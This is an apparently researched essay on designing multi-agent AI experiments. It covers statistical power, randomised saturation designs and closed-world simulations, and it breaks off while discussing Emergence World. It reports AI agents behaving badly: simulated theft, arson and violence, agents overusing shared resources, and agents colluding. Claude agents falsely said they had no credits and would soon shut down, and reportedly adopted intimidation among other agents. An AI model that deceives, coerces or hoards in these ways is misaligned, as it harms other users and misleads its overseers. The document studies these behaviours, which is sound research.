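# Experiments that approximate society-scale deployment of AI agents: how to design them and what small studies can show

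## What these experiments try to approximate, and why

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, one after another, to complete a task. In a society-scale deployment, very many agents act for different people and firms and interact with one another. Researchers can't yet observe such a deployment in full, so they build small populations of agents, let them interact, and try to infer how a large population would behave.

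### Agents, populations and the deployment behind them

An agent is a language model with instructions, memory and often tools that chooses actions over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes what happened, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, feeds the results back, and supplies tools and memory. An assistant that searches for flights, pays for one, detects a cancellation and rebooks works in such a loop, whereas a chatbot that answers a single question does not.

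The population is all the agents in one experiment, and the population size, N, is their number. N can be much larger than the number of agents in a single interaction. In a market where 1,000 agents bargain in pairs, N is 1,000, even though each bargain involves only two. The target deployment is the real population the experimenters hope to learn about.

Several features make a society-scale deployment hard to copy in an experiment. Its agents belong to many owners with different interests. Yet a handful of models may run nearly all of them, because software is easy to duplicate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. The agents have tools and money, so their mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. They run for months, and what they store in memory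 early on affects what they do later. People also react to them, for example by changing prices or switching agents off.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Despite its size, the platform is hardly a society, because one company owns every agent and screens every action before it takes effect. This places it in the tier that Reid and colleagues call singular governance. Their other two tiers are federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Society-scale deployment mostly means these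 two tiers.

The experiments are far smaller than a society-scale deployment. The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents share a group chat and pursue common goals. It has 27 agents that run for eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Many controlled studies use fewer agents.

### Why testing agents one at a time can mislead

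Suppose twenty assistants, each with its own owner, all rely on one online service. The service answers at most 100 requests a minute, and when it gets more, it chooses at random which ones to answer. The more answers an assistant gets, the better it does its job.

If each of the twenty assistants sends 5 requests a minute, the service answers all 100. If one assistant doubles its rate to 10, the total rises to 105 and each request has about a 95% chance of being answered. That assistant gains by doubling, because it now gets about 9.5 answers a minute, while the others drop to about 4.8. If all twenty double, the service receives 200 requests and rejects half, so each assistant gets 5 answers again but sends twice as many requests. No assistant can then do better by returning to 5 requests alone, because it would get only about 2.6 answers while the other nineteen kept sending 10.

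A developer who tests one of these assistants alone sees it send 10 requests and get 10 answers. The test is accurate, but repeating it twenty times would reveal nothing more, because the problem is the total number of requests from all the assistants. Real software can increase that total. *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents that share access to a language model, describes how each agent retries its rejected requests independently, which can add load when the service has no spare capacity.

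Hammond and colleagues give the more everyday example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the fifteen models tested sustained the resource only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to how current agents behave, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource remains.

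Agents can also use shared resources inefficiently without being greedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two simulated servers. Server A had room for six jobs a round and server B had room for two. In one condition, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first went to A, the ten that A rejected all went to B, and the eight still left all went back to A. The groups took four rounds to finish jobs that would fit into two at full capacity.

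In a later test the researchers broke A, repaired it, and showed the nine agents that still had jobs a record of a success there. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, all nine chose A whenever they also had a description of how the server could recover. They had the same information and drew the same conclusion from it. Nobody used B, so only six jobs got done out of a possible eight. If one agent had switched to B, it would have been certain to succeed, and the other agents' chances at A would have risen from 6/9 to 6/8.

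In tests of two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the researchers added an unexplained number to each agent's prompt, giving the members of a group either identical or distinct numbers. Groups with distinct numbers spread their requests over both servers and finished more jobs, although agents' overall rate of choosing each server barely changed. Measuring only how often an agent picks server A would therefore have shown almost no difference between the better and worse groups.

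Agents' collective behavior also depends on their surroundings. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource that had room for one to six of them. Populations with diverse models and a simple form of learning overloaded the resource more than the simplest population did when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less when it was above. This evidence is only suggestive. The models were tiny by current standards, each agent decided only whether to try for access, and outside code turned the model's forecast into a weighted coin flip. The simplest population used no working language model, only coin flips that Johnson had set to match the capacity on average. Still, a test of one agent could not reveal an effect that depends on the ratio of capacity to population. Group size can also matter in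 its own right, in some experiments enough to reverse a preference.

### Three ways for a population to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but when the two models were paired in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

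Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. The term covers any outcome that the agents could change to make at least one of them better off and none worse off. War is an example, and so are the twenty assistants if their useless extra requests have any downside. The crowd at server A also counts, even though no agent had a reason to want it.

Collusion is cooperation where we want competition. Hammond and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than language-model agents, and nobody needed to program them to collude.

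Researchers have not studied miscoordination, conflict and collusion equally. *Survey of multi-agent LLM evaluations*, a student project, found that 26 of 32 papers measured miscoordination and only 5 measured collusion. This imbalance matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, the most studied of the three, to shrink as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, while conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable.

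### The 2024 proposal and its obstacles

In *The need for multi-agent experiments*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Soto (2024) made an early case for running such experiments at scale. Soto splits AI's effect on society into two steps. First, developers and users put agents with certain properties into certain positions. Then those agents interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has mostly dealt with the first step, and Soto wants people to work on the second as well.

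Soto argues that detailed simulations can reveal dynamics that simple mathematical models leave out, and can help theorists see what is worth proving. Militaries have used wargames in this way for over a century, and epidemiologists simulate populations person by person. With AI, experimenters can also test the very agents they are worried about. For instance, they could study whether everyone is better or worse off when agents can make more credible commitments, or which small change to an agent's dispositions does the most good when only a minority of agents have it.

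According to Soto, this work matters only if three conditions hold. First, no single system takes over quickly. Second, individual agents are aligned well enough, since studying how loyal agents bargain is of little use if agents ignore their owners. Third, sufficiently intelligent agents don't solve their coordination problems without help. Soto gives the third condition a 65% chance of holding, at least where the problem is catastrophic conflict.

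Sceptics usually dispute the first condition. They expect one AI system to cross a threshold, improve itself very fast, and become more powerful than all other systems combined. Everything important would then happen inside one agent, and research on populations would be moot. Soto leans towards a future with many moderately superhuman agents but defends the weaker claim that nobody should be nearly certain of the single-system outcome. Soto adds that even if one system does win, the interactions before that point could shape what it is like. The sceptics have a point about where to put effort if the only concern is the very long run. Their argument doesn't apply to the overloaded service, which requires only ordinary agents and a few impatient owners.

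Soto also lists five obstacles, the first of which is limited computing power. An experimenter can try only a few of the countless ways a deployment might start and has to extrapolate from those. The main experiment of Ezaki and colleagues involved 288 groups of 16 agents, each making at most four decisions, for a total of at most 18,432. Anthropic's platform passed a billion decisions in a month, and most were surely more complicated than choosing between two servers.

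The next obstacle is that more realistic experiments can be less safe. The easiest way to give agents a realistic internet is to connect them to the real one, where their mistakes can do harm. Soto hopes that fast agents will deal mainly with one another, so that a simulation can model the outside world in less detail. This seems plausible for agents that trade with each other all day, but less so for assistants whose owners read the results and change their minds.

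Even if experiments were free to run, someone would still have to read the transcripts. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. Large experiments would need similar help from AI, and the experimenters would then have to trust the AI's reading.

Soto's fourth worry is that the experiments will shift a few probabilities but discover nothing that people weren't already tracking. The server study partly supports this worry, since Ezaki and colleagues connect it with old results on crowded bars and congested roads, where better information need not help the group. Their experiment adds that all five current models left capacity unused after agents shared the good news, and that a meaningless number could reduce the loss in two of them. These findings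 could help an operator even if the general pattern was predictable from theory.

The fifth obstacle is unforeseen problems. For example, the work could prove too tedious, deployment could happen before the work is done, or the dynamics could be too chaotic for any sample to be informative. Soto thinks the only way to find out is to try. Soto's biggest worry, which applies to the whole list of obstacles, is that short and simple experiments may not generalise to a long and complicated world, and that some of the assumptions needed to generalise may stay untestable.

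### Simulating people and testing agents

Studies in which language models talk, trade or vote in an artificial society can look almost identical but have different aims. Some use the models as substitutes for people in order to learn about people. Others study the agents themselves, because agents are what will be deployed. Johnson explicitly places his study in the second group. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that groups of language models need their own theories and methods, since each model brings prior knowledge and built-in values into the group.

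Suppose that simulated diners book every table in town. If they represent people, the researcher must show that people in the same position would do this too, and if people wouldn't, the simulation has failed. If they represent booking assistants, the result is a valid finding provided that the assistants people actually use would do the same, even if people themselves wouldn't.

The two kinds of study therefore have to meet different tests. A study of simulated people needs human data for comparison, which often exists already. If its result disappears when the model changes, that is a bad sign, because the people being simulated haven't changed. A study of agents needs to match the models, instructions, tools and memory of the deployed agents. Its result may be sound even if it holds for one model and fails for another, but it then applies only to deployments that use the first model, and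 it can go out of date with the next release. The researcher may also have nothing to check the result against if the target deployment doesn't exist yet.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, shows what funders now ask of the second kind. Test environments should reproduce the behaviour of the most advanced agents at a realistic scale, safely and in a form that others can repeat. They should also come with a principled account of when their conclusions can be trusted. The foundation acknowledges that scale and fidelity conflict, and suggests using smaller models as proxies for the expensive ones. Such a proxy has to resemble the agent it replaces, so evidence that it resembles a person would not validate it.

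When the target deployment includes people, some experiments need evidence both that their agents behave like deployed agents and that their simulated people behave like real ones. For example, a study might have shopping assistants haggle with shopkeepers played by a language model. If those shopkeepers behave very differently from human shopkeepers, the prices the study reports will be wrong, even if the assistants behave like deployed assistants.

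## Choosing the question, the comparison and the number of runs

A worry about deployed agents is usually too vague to test. For example, "Premium assistants will crowd everyone else out" may be true in some marketplaces but not others, and no experiment could refute it as worded. To test such a worry, an experimenter has to decide which deployment it concerns, what to change, what to measure, what to compare the result with, and which result would lead someone to act differently.

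### From a worry to a testable question

Suppose people's AI assistants compete on a booking platform for scarce places on a swimming course. A company plans to sell an upgrade that makes its assistant faster and more persistent, and the platform's operator worries that people without the upgrade will stop getting places.

The target deployment is this platform at a busy hour, with many owners' assistants acting at once. The experiment varies the share of assistants that have the upgrade and keeps the number of places, the models and the instructions fixed. The outcome is the proportion of ordinary owners who get a place, and the comparison population is the same platform with no upgraded assistants. The operator might decide in advance to restrict the upgrade if that proportion falls by 3 percentage points or more. The question is then whether it falls by at least that much when a tenth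 of the assistants have the upgrade. Either answer is possible, and the operator would know what to do in each case.

The choice of outcome matters because different outcomes can lead to different conclusions. If welfare means the total benefit to all owners, moving a place from one owner to another who values it equally leaves welfare unchanged. The same move can still raise the concentration of wealth, which an experimenter might measure as the share of all money held by the richest tenth. Experimenters need to define fraud before the first run, for example as taking payment for goods the seller doesn't have, because readers of transcripts will otherwise disagree about which bargains were dishonest and which were merely hard.

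*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, recommends picking one primary measure before the experiment, adding a few secondary ones, and reporting them all, even the unflattering ones. This matters a great deal for populations of agents, whose transcripts can yield hundreds of measures. If an experimenter tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the upgrade affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

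The comparison population should be whatever would exist if the decision went the other way. For the booking platform, that means today's assistants. Comparing against assistants that book at random would make almost any upgrade look good.

Sometimes an experiment needs more than one comparison to show what caused an effect. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied whether interaction changes copies of the same model. In each run, eight copies received private briefs about how to spend a public budget. They answered a short personality questionnaire, discussed the budget for 30 rounds, and answered the questionnaire again. Other copies had the same briefs but no discussion. Summed over five personality traits, answers shifted by about 0.9 points more in the groups that talked. But about three-quarters of that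 extra shift also appeared in another condition, where each copy did a similar amount of writing alone. The remaining 0.2 points could easily be chance. Without the solo condition, readers would have attributed the whole shift to conversation, when solitary writing mostly reproduces it.

### Choosing a setting

Experimenters can study the same question in an abstract game, a closed world or a live setting. In an abstract game, agents choose among a few fixed moves with known payoffs. Ezaki and colleagues, for example, had agents choose between two servers. A closed world is a simulated environment, such as a town or a market, whose agents can't affect real people or systems. In a live setting, agents deal with real people, real accounts or the open internet.

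| Setting | What the experimenter controls | What it leaves out | Cost | How often it can be repeated | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract game | Rules, payoffs, information, and who meets whom | Tools, long histories, moves that nobody listed, people | Low: a few short model calls per agent | Often hundreds of times | Does an incentive or a rule change collective behaviour? How does the result depend on scarcity or on the share of upgraded agents? |
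| Closed world | Starting conditions, tools, simulated people and institutions | Real people's reactions, real money, shocks from outside | Medium to high: many calls per agent, with growing memories | From once to a few dozen times | Which strategies do agents find when they can talk, trade and remember? Does a safeguard hold up over a long period? |
| Live setting | The agents' instructions and permissions, and sometimes who gets an agent | A matching world without the agents, and anything too harmful to allow | High: supervision, security and liability as well as computing | Often only once under the same conditions | How do people and outside systems respond? Does a simulated result appear in practice? |

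A sensible choice is the simplest setting that contains the suspected cause. If the operator worries only that faster assistants will take places from slower ones, an abstract game is enough. If the operator worries that assistants will invent customers to hold several places, the experiment needs at least a closed world with accounts, messages and forms. To learn whether swimmers will abandon the platform in disgust, the experimenter probably needs a live setting with real swimmers.

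Cost also limits the number of repeat runs, which show how much results vary by chance. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for long social simulations, repeated its cheap artificial tasks but ran its multi-year economic forecasts only once each, because repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. Emergence World, a simulated town of agents, also had few runs per condition. It therefore often makes sense to use a game to find out which conditions matter, then spend the closed-world budget on repeating those.

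### Why upgrading a few agents can mislead

Suppose 100 identical assistants compete for 50 places, so each succeeds 50% of the time. An experimenter picks 10 at random and upgrades them, and they now succeed 90% of the time. They take 9 places, which leaves 41 for the other 90 assistants, who succeed about 46% of the time. The measured gain is 44 percentage points. But upgrading all 100 assistants would leave the success rate at 50%, because there would still be only 50 places.

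Random selection doesn't prevent this mistake, because it only ensures that the two groups were alike at the start, and the upgrade then affects both. Of the 44 points, 40 are the upgraded assistants' improvement on the original 50%. The other 4 are the ordinary assistants' loss, which the comparison includes in the benefit. The upgraded assistants gain 4 places, while the ordinary ones lose 4.

The measured gain also depends on how many assistants are upgraded. If half of them have the upgrade and still succeed 90% of the time, they take 45 places and leave 5 for the other 50. The gap in success rates is then 80 percentage points, so a larger trial would make the upgrade look almost twice as good, even though it adds no places. Each owner still has a reason to buy it, just as each of the twenty assistants sharing an online service had a reason to double its requests.

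Treating one agent can affect others even when they aren't competing. Suppose the upgrade lets assistants recognise fraudulent sellers and warn the rest of the market. Assistants without the upgrade then benefit too, so the gap between the groups could be close to zero even though everyone is much safer, and a small trial would understate the benefit. But if each assistant only tidies its own owner's calendar, a comparison within one population is probably fine.

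The amount of displacement depends on whether supply responds to demand. The swimming course has a fixed number of places, but a club whose course fills within seconds might open a second one. The same issue arises with jobs, and economists have tested it there on real people.

### Varying the share that gets the upgrade

In France, private agencies offered intensive job-search help to graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested whether this help created employment or only let some job seekers take jobs from others, in what they call "a game of musical chairs". They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each share of eligible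 job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would receive the offer.

In this design, some untreated people live among people who were offered help, and others live in areas where nobody was. Eight months later, job seekers who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than untreated people in the same areas. But those untreated neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas without the programme. The offer therefore improved a job seeker's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme, a difference that could easily be chance. The 2.1-point loss is also uncertain, since it was significant only at the 10% level. In the most competitive job markets, the loss was 7.7 points, according to a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research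 network.

Only 35% of the people offered help enrolled. Comparing them with their untreated neighbours suggests that the programme produced 57 long-term jobs per 1,000 participants. Comparing them with people in areas that had no programme lowers the estimate to 36. The same areas also had about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 participants, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them amounts to 48 jobs. On these estimates, untreated people lost more jobs than participants gained, though Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative total too seriously, because zero is well within the margin of error. Their data do show that the usual comparison, with untreated neighbours, would have made the programme look far better than it was.

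The effects on employment had vanished by twelve months. The programme seems mostly to have helped some people find work sooner while others waited longer. If an experiment with agents stops early, researchers could similarly mistake a temporary advantage for a lasting one.

Statisticians call this a randomised saturation design, where saturation is the share of each group that receives the treatment. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) credits the idea to Hudgens and Halloran (2008), who proposed it as a compromise between treating the same share of every group and treating all or none of each group.

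For the booking platform, an experimenter could create 50 separate populations of 100 assistants and randomly assign ten populations to each of the five upgrade shares used in the French experiment. The populations with no upgrades would show the original 50% success rate. Comparing their assistants with the ordinary assistants in partly upgraded populations would measure the harm from displacement. Comparing them with the assistants in fully upgraded populations would measure the overall benefit of upgrading everyone, which is zero in this example. If the experimenter cares only about this total effect, most of the runs should go to the 0% and 100% populations. The intermediate shares are worth including when the real upgrade will reach only some owners, or when the harm might appear only above some threshold.

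Agents have two advantages over French job seekers as experimental subjects. The first is that groups of agents are easier to keep separate. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) sets out the standard assumption that treatment in one group doesn't affect anyone in another. Crépon and colleagues had to defend this assumption by pointing to the low mobility of French workers. Simulated populations satisfy it almost automatically, provided that they don't share a memory, a tool or a limited connection to the model.

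The other advantage is that the experimenter can treat every competitor. In the French study, the economists had trouble telling whether the harm grew with the share treated, partly because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers. Raising the treated share of graduates from 25% to 75% changed the treated share of all young job seekers by only 9.5 points. The economists got more statistical power by pooling all the areas with any treatment and comparing them with the areas that had none. An experiment with agents would have the same problem if it upgraded only one small company's assistants.

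Liu and colleagues also state an assumption that agents may violate more easily. The standard analysis assumes that an agent's outcome depends on its own treatment and on how many others in its group are treated, but not on which ones. This is reasonable when every assistant competes equally for the same places. It could fail if one assistant acts as a broker for fifty others, because upgrading the broker would matter far more than upgrading one of its clients. In that case, the experimenter would have to vary the broker's treatment separately.

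### The run is the sample

Fifty populations of 100 assistants contain 5,000 agents but don't provide 5,000 independent observations, because agents in the same run share a history. If one agent starts a rumour on the first day, the rumour may alter a hundred decisions by the tenth. Another run might have no rumour. Krishnamachari describes an analogous mistake in network research, where a student simulates a million data packets in one run and claims a sample of a million, despite having observed only one experimental unit a million times.

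The safest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the success rate of its ordinary assistants, and compare those numbers across runs. This is the only option for an outcome that belongs to the whole population, such as whether the market collapsed, because each run produces only one such outcome. An experimenter who wants to compare upgraded and ordinary assistants within populations can use the gap between them in each run as that run's number.

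When the outcome belongs to individual agents, a standard formula gives the amount of information lost. The within-run correlation, ρ, is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run have the same outcome. With m agents per run, the experimenter divides the total number of agents by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 30 runs of 20 agents and a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same run, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 600 agents provide about as much information as 57 independent ones. Treating them as 600 independent agents would make the error bars less than a third as wide as they should be.

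Adding agents to each run hardly improves precision. With 200 agents per run instead of 20, the experiment has 6,000 agents, but they are equivalent to only about 60 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs to 60, still with 20 agents each, raises that figure to about 114 and uses only 1,200 agents. Many small runs are therefore better than a few large ones, provided population size doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, small runs may give a very precise estimate that doesn't apply to the larger population being studied.

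The correlation has to be estimated from data, and it needn't be large. Across four combinations of condition and scenario, Zheng and colleagues estimated values from about −0.08 to 0.13. At the upper end, a run of eight agents gave about as much information as four independent agents. Those agents mostly talked in pairs about a budget, so the estimates are a poor guide to a market where everyone reacts to the same price. The correlation could be much higher there, and a short pilot would be a better basis for planning.

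Separate runs can also fail to be independent, or can differ for reasons unrelated to the condition being tested. A provider may update a model halfway through an experiment, or a busy server may slow the agents down in the afternoon. Krishnamachari's advice for testing computer systems also applies to these experiments. He recommends starting both conditions from the same state, running them in random order, and analysing the difference within each pair. In one of Zheng and colleagues' DeepSeek comparisons, the runs with interaction and the runs without it used different model names from the provider, and nobody recorded the exact versions, so any difference between those conditions might come from the model.

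Running one scenario thirty times provides evidence only about that scenario. In the same study, interaction changed how readily agents conformed to others when the budget concerned a changing workplace, but had no detectable effect when it concerned community grants. To make claims about budget discussions in general, an experimenter needs to sample different budgets as well as repeat the runs.

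### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed to study a rare disaster depends on the failure rate the study aims to rule out. If a population fails in a proportion p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all avoid failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 10% failure rate, 30 runs would all avoid failure only about 4% of the time, so 30 runs without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the rate. They are weak evidence against a 1% rate, at which 30 runs would all avoid failure 74% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure. When no run fails, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

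The number of runs should depend on the failure rate that would change the decision, so the experimenter needs to name that rate at the start. An upper bound of 10% on the failure rate may be adequate for deciding whether to continue with a prototype, but it would do little to reassure an operator who will run a thousand separate markets, since up to a hundred of them could fail.

Comparing two conditions can require even more runs. Suppose fraud breaks out in 20% of ordinary populations and a safeguard reduces this to 10%. An experimenter needs about 200 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring how much money is lost to fraud can require far fewer runs than recording whether any fraud happened. If the safeguard lowers the average loss by one standard deviation (the typical variation between runs), about 16 runs per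 condition would be enough. If it lowers the loss by half that much, the experiment would need about 63. It would need more if losses were tiny in most runs and enormous in a few.

Very small experiments can't reach conventional significance. Suppose three runs with a safeguard all turn out better than three runs without it. If the safeguard did nothing, all 20 ways of assigning the six results to the two groups, three to each, would have been equally likely. Two of them are as extreme as the observed result (the observed assignment and its reverse), so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, the lowest this test can give with three runs per group. Zheng and colleagues reached this limit when they tested whether their result depended on the agents' memory system, and they rightly call that test exploratory.

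Five runs per condition can give a p-value as low as 0.008, which is low enough to be significant only if the experimenter makes few comparisons. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing a population of agents, with five runs of each. On four measures, every run under the strictest rules scored higher than every run under the loosest. But the researchers made 15 comparisons, and no result was significant after they multiplied the p-values by 15 to allow for this. Results this clear-cut would have been significant with one more run per condition, or with one primary outcome named in advance.

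These limits also apply to experiments that vary the treated share, because each share is randomly assigned to whole populations. Liu and colleagues' basic test compares untreated agents at two treated shares by shuffling the shares among populations, not among individual agents. The test is valid even with few populations, but with three at each share, the p-value again cannot fall below 0.10. For larger studies, *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives a method for choosing the number of groups.

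Krishnamachari suggests 10 runs per condition as a practical minimum, 30 as a comfortable number, and substantially more for studying extreme outcomes. Some closed-world studies already meet the higher figure. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate month-long periods from Voat, a real forum. It criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs, which don't show how much the outcome varies by chance.

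A single long run can still be worth doing, as long as the claim doesn't go beyond what was checked. If assistants invent false customers in the only run of an expensive simulated market, the operator knows that those assistants can do so in that market and can read the transcript to see how. If they don't, the operator learns little about how rare the behavior is, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs in which it would occur is still 95%.

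## Building a closed world: simulated towns and markets

The booking platform's operator needs a closed world to test whether assistants will invent customers to hold several swimming places. Someone has to write that world's accounts, forms and messages, and the choices they make in each one can determine the result before any agent acts.

### The parts of a closed world

The state of the world is everything the software keeps track of, such as who holds each place and how much money each owner has. The rules determine how actions change that state. The software enforces some rules, while others appear only in the agents' instructions. If the booking software checks every account against a list of real swimmers, no assistant can invent a customer, whichever model it runs on, so the experiment tests the software rather than the assistants.

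Agents act through tools, so a behaviour is impossible if the tool it needs is missing. A tool with only one purpose can also suggest that purpose. Assistants would probably invent more customers if they had a button labelled "create fake account" than if they had to think of misusing an ordinary sign-up form.

The builder also decides what each agent sees and remembers. Assistants that can see how many places the others hold might copy the hoarders or report them. The simplest option for memory is to have each assistant start every day with none, but then they can't bear grudges or build up trust.

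Random pairing is the easiest way to decide who meets whom, but in a population of 1,000, two agents rarely meet again, so cheating has few consequences for the cheater. The order and timing of turns can also favour some agents. If the software runs them in the same order every round, the first agent on the list gets the best places, and an experimenter could mistake this for skill. If agents act as soon as their models produce an output, those with faster models get more turns.

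Scarcity and payoffs determine how much conflict there is between agents. If there are 100 places for 100 assistants, there is no conflict to observe. Scoring assistants by the places they hold, instead of by how many people get to swim, rewards hoarding. Institutions such as votes and reputation scores may or may not restrain the agents, and a ban won't deter an assistant that can return under a new name.

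Finally, the log limits what the experimenter can find out afterwards. Software can count uses of a "steal" tool automatically, but to check whether an ordinary message was a lie, the experimenter needs a record of what was true when the agent sent it.

### Emergence World: five towns of ten agents

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, and they chose which runs to report. Earlier worlds ran for less time. The researchers report that Smallville, a simulated town from Stanford, covered one to seven simulated days, and that Project Sid, a society of agents in the game Minecraft, ran for four hours.

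The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station, and over 120 tools, many of which work only in a particular place. Each agent has a job, a record of past events, a diary and a list of its relationships. Its energy falls constantly, and it dies if its energy runs out. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three and earn more by describing their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also pass laws, create new agents or remove existing ones if 70% vote in favour.

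Akkil and colleagues compared five towns with the same jobs, rules and starting conditions. Four ran on a single model each. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. To save money, the researchers mostly used the companies' smaller or faster models.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
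| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died within about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all died within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

A crime was a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Failed attempts and lies didn't count. The crime totals for the single-model towns come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a company post with the same title as the paper. Both the post and Desmarais's Euronews report, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, give 352 crimes for the mixed town. The paper gives 237, which is the better figure because the paper's breakdown by agent and type of crime adds up to it. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference. Desmarais also writes that the mixed town used three models, but the paper lists four.

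These totals depend heavily on how long the agents lived. The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but each averaged about 46 a day while it lasted. In the mixed town, crime levelled off late in the run, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that few agents were left to commit crimes, since according to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

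The town's design also encouraged crime. Every agent had an "influence" score to maintain, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, though it also described physical violence as criminal. Agents needed credits to stay alive, and a thief got all of the victim's credits, up to ten. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. All five towns had the same text, so it can't by itself explain why they turned out differently. But we can't infer much from the 683 crimes about how Gemini agents would behave in a town that didn't reward violence.

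Akkil and colleagues say only that they ran each configuration "several times", and they report one run of each, which they call representative. They found that the numbers varied between runs but the general character of each town stayed the same. Without the other results, readers can't check this or tell whether the Grok town always died out or only usually did.

The researchers' labels for the outcomes don't settle the matter either, because they don't always match the researchers' own definitions. A town counts as collapsed if fewer than half its agents are still operating at some point before the 15 days are up. Three towns ended with fewer than half, but the researchers label only Grok's a collapse. They call the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, a label their definition limits to towns with intact populations, even though all ten of its agents had died.

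### What changed over two weeks

In the Grok town, the first punch came within hours, so a one-day test would have caught the violence. The Claude town changed later. Akkil and colleagues had a language model screen every logged action in all five towns for violations, including deception. The model flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days but had flagged 29 actions by the end.

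The researchers checked these flags against the credit records. In 18 cases, an agent had told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down when it still had unspent credits. The other 11 were from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the town would react. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because a lie sent to five agents counted five times.

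The town with no crimes therefore had the most confirmed lies, and a one-week run would have missed them. The Grok town had 4 confirmed lies in about four days, nearly the same daily rate, so the Claude town's higher total doesn't mean Claude agents are unusually dishonest.

The checking mattered because the screening model often flagged honest statements as lies. In the mixed town, it flagged 28 actions as deceptive. The researchers confirmed 12, rejected 7 and couldn't verify 9. In some of the false alarms, there and in other towns, agents had truthfully reported a theft or a fire.

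Even the records can mislead when an institution breaks down. Agents in the mixed town proposed creating a new member called Lux, and the town hall software marked the proposal as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing to welcome it. Akkil and colleagues later counted a claim about Lux as misinformation because the town's records contained no agent by that name. Whoever made the claim may have relied on the town hall's false report that the proposal had been implemented.

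### Did Claude agents change in mixed company?

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, an effect it calls normative drift.

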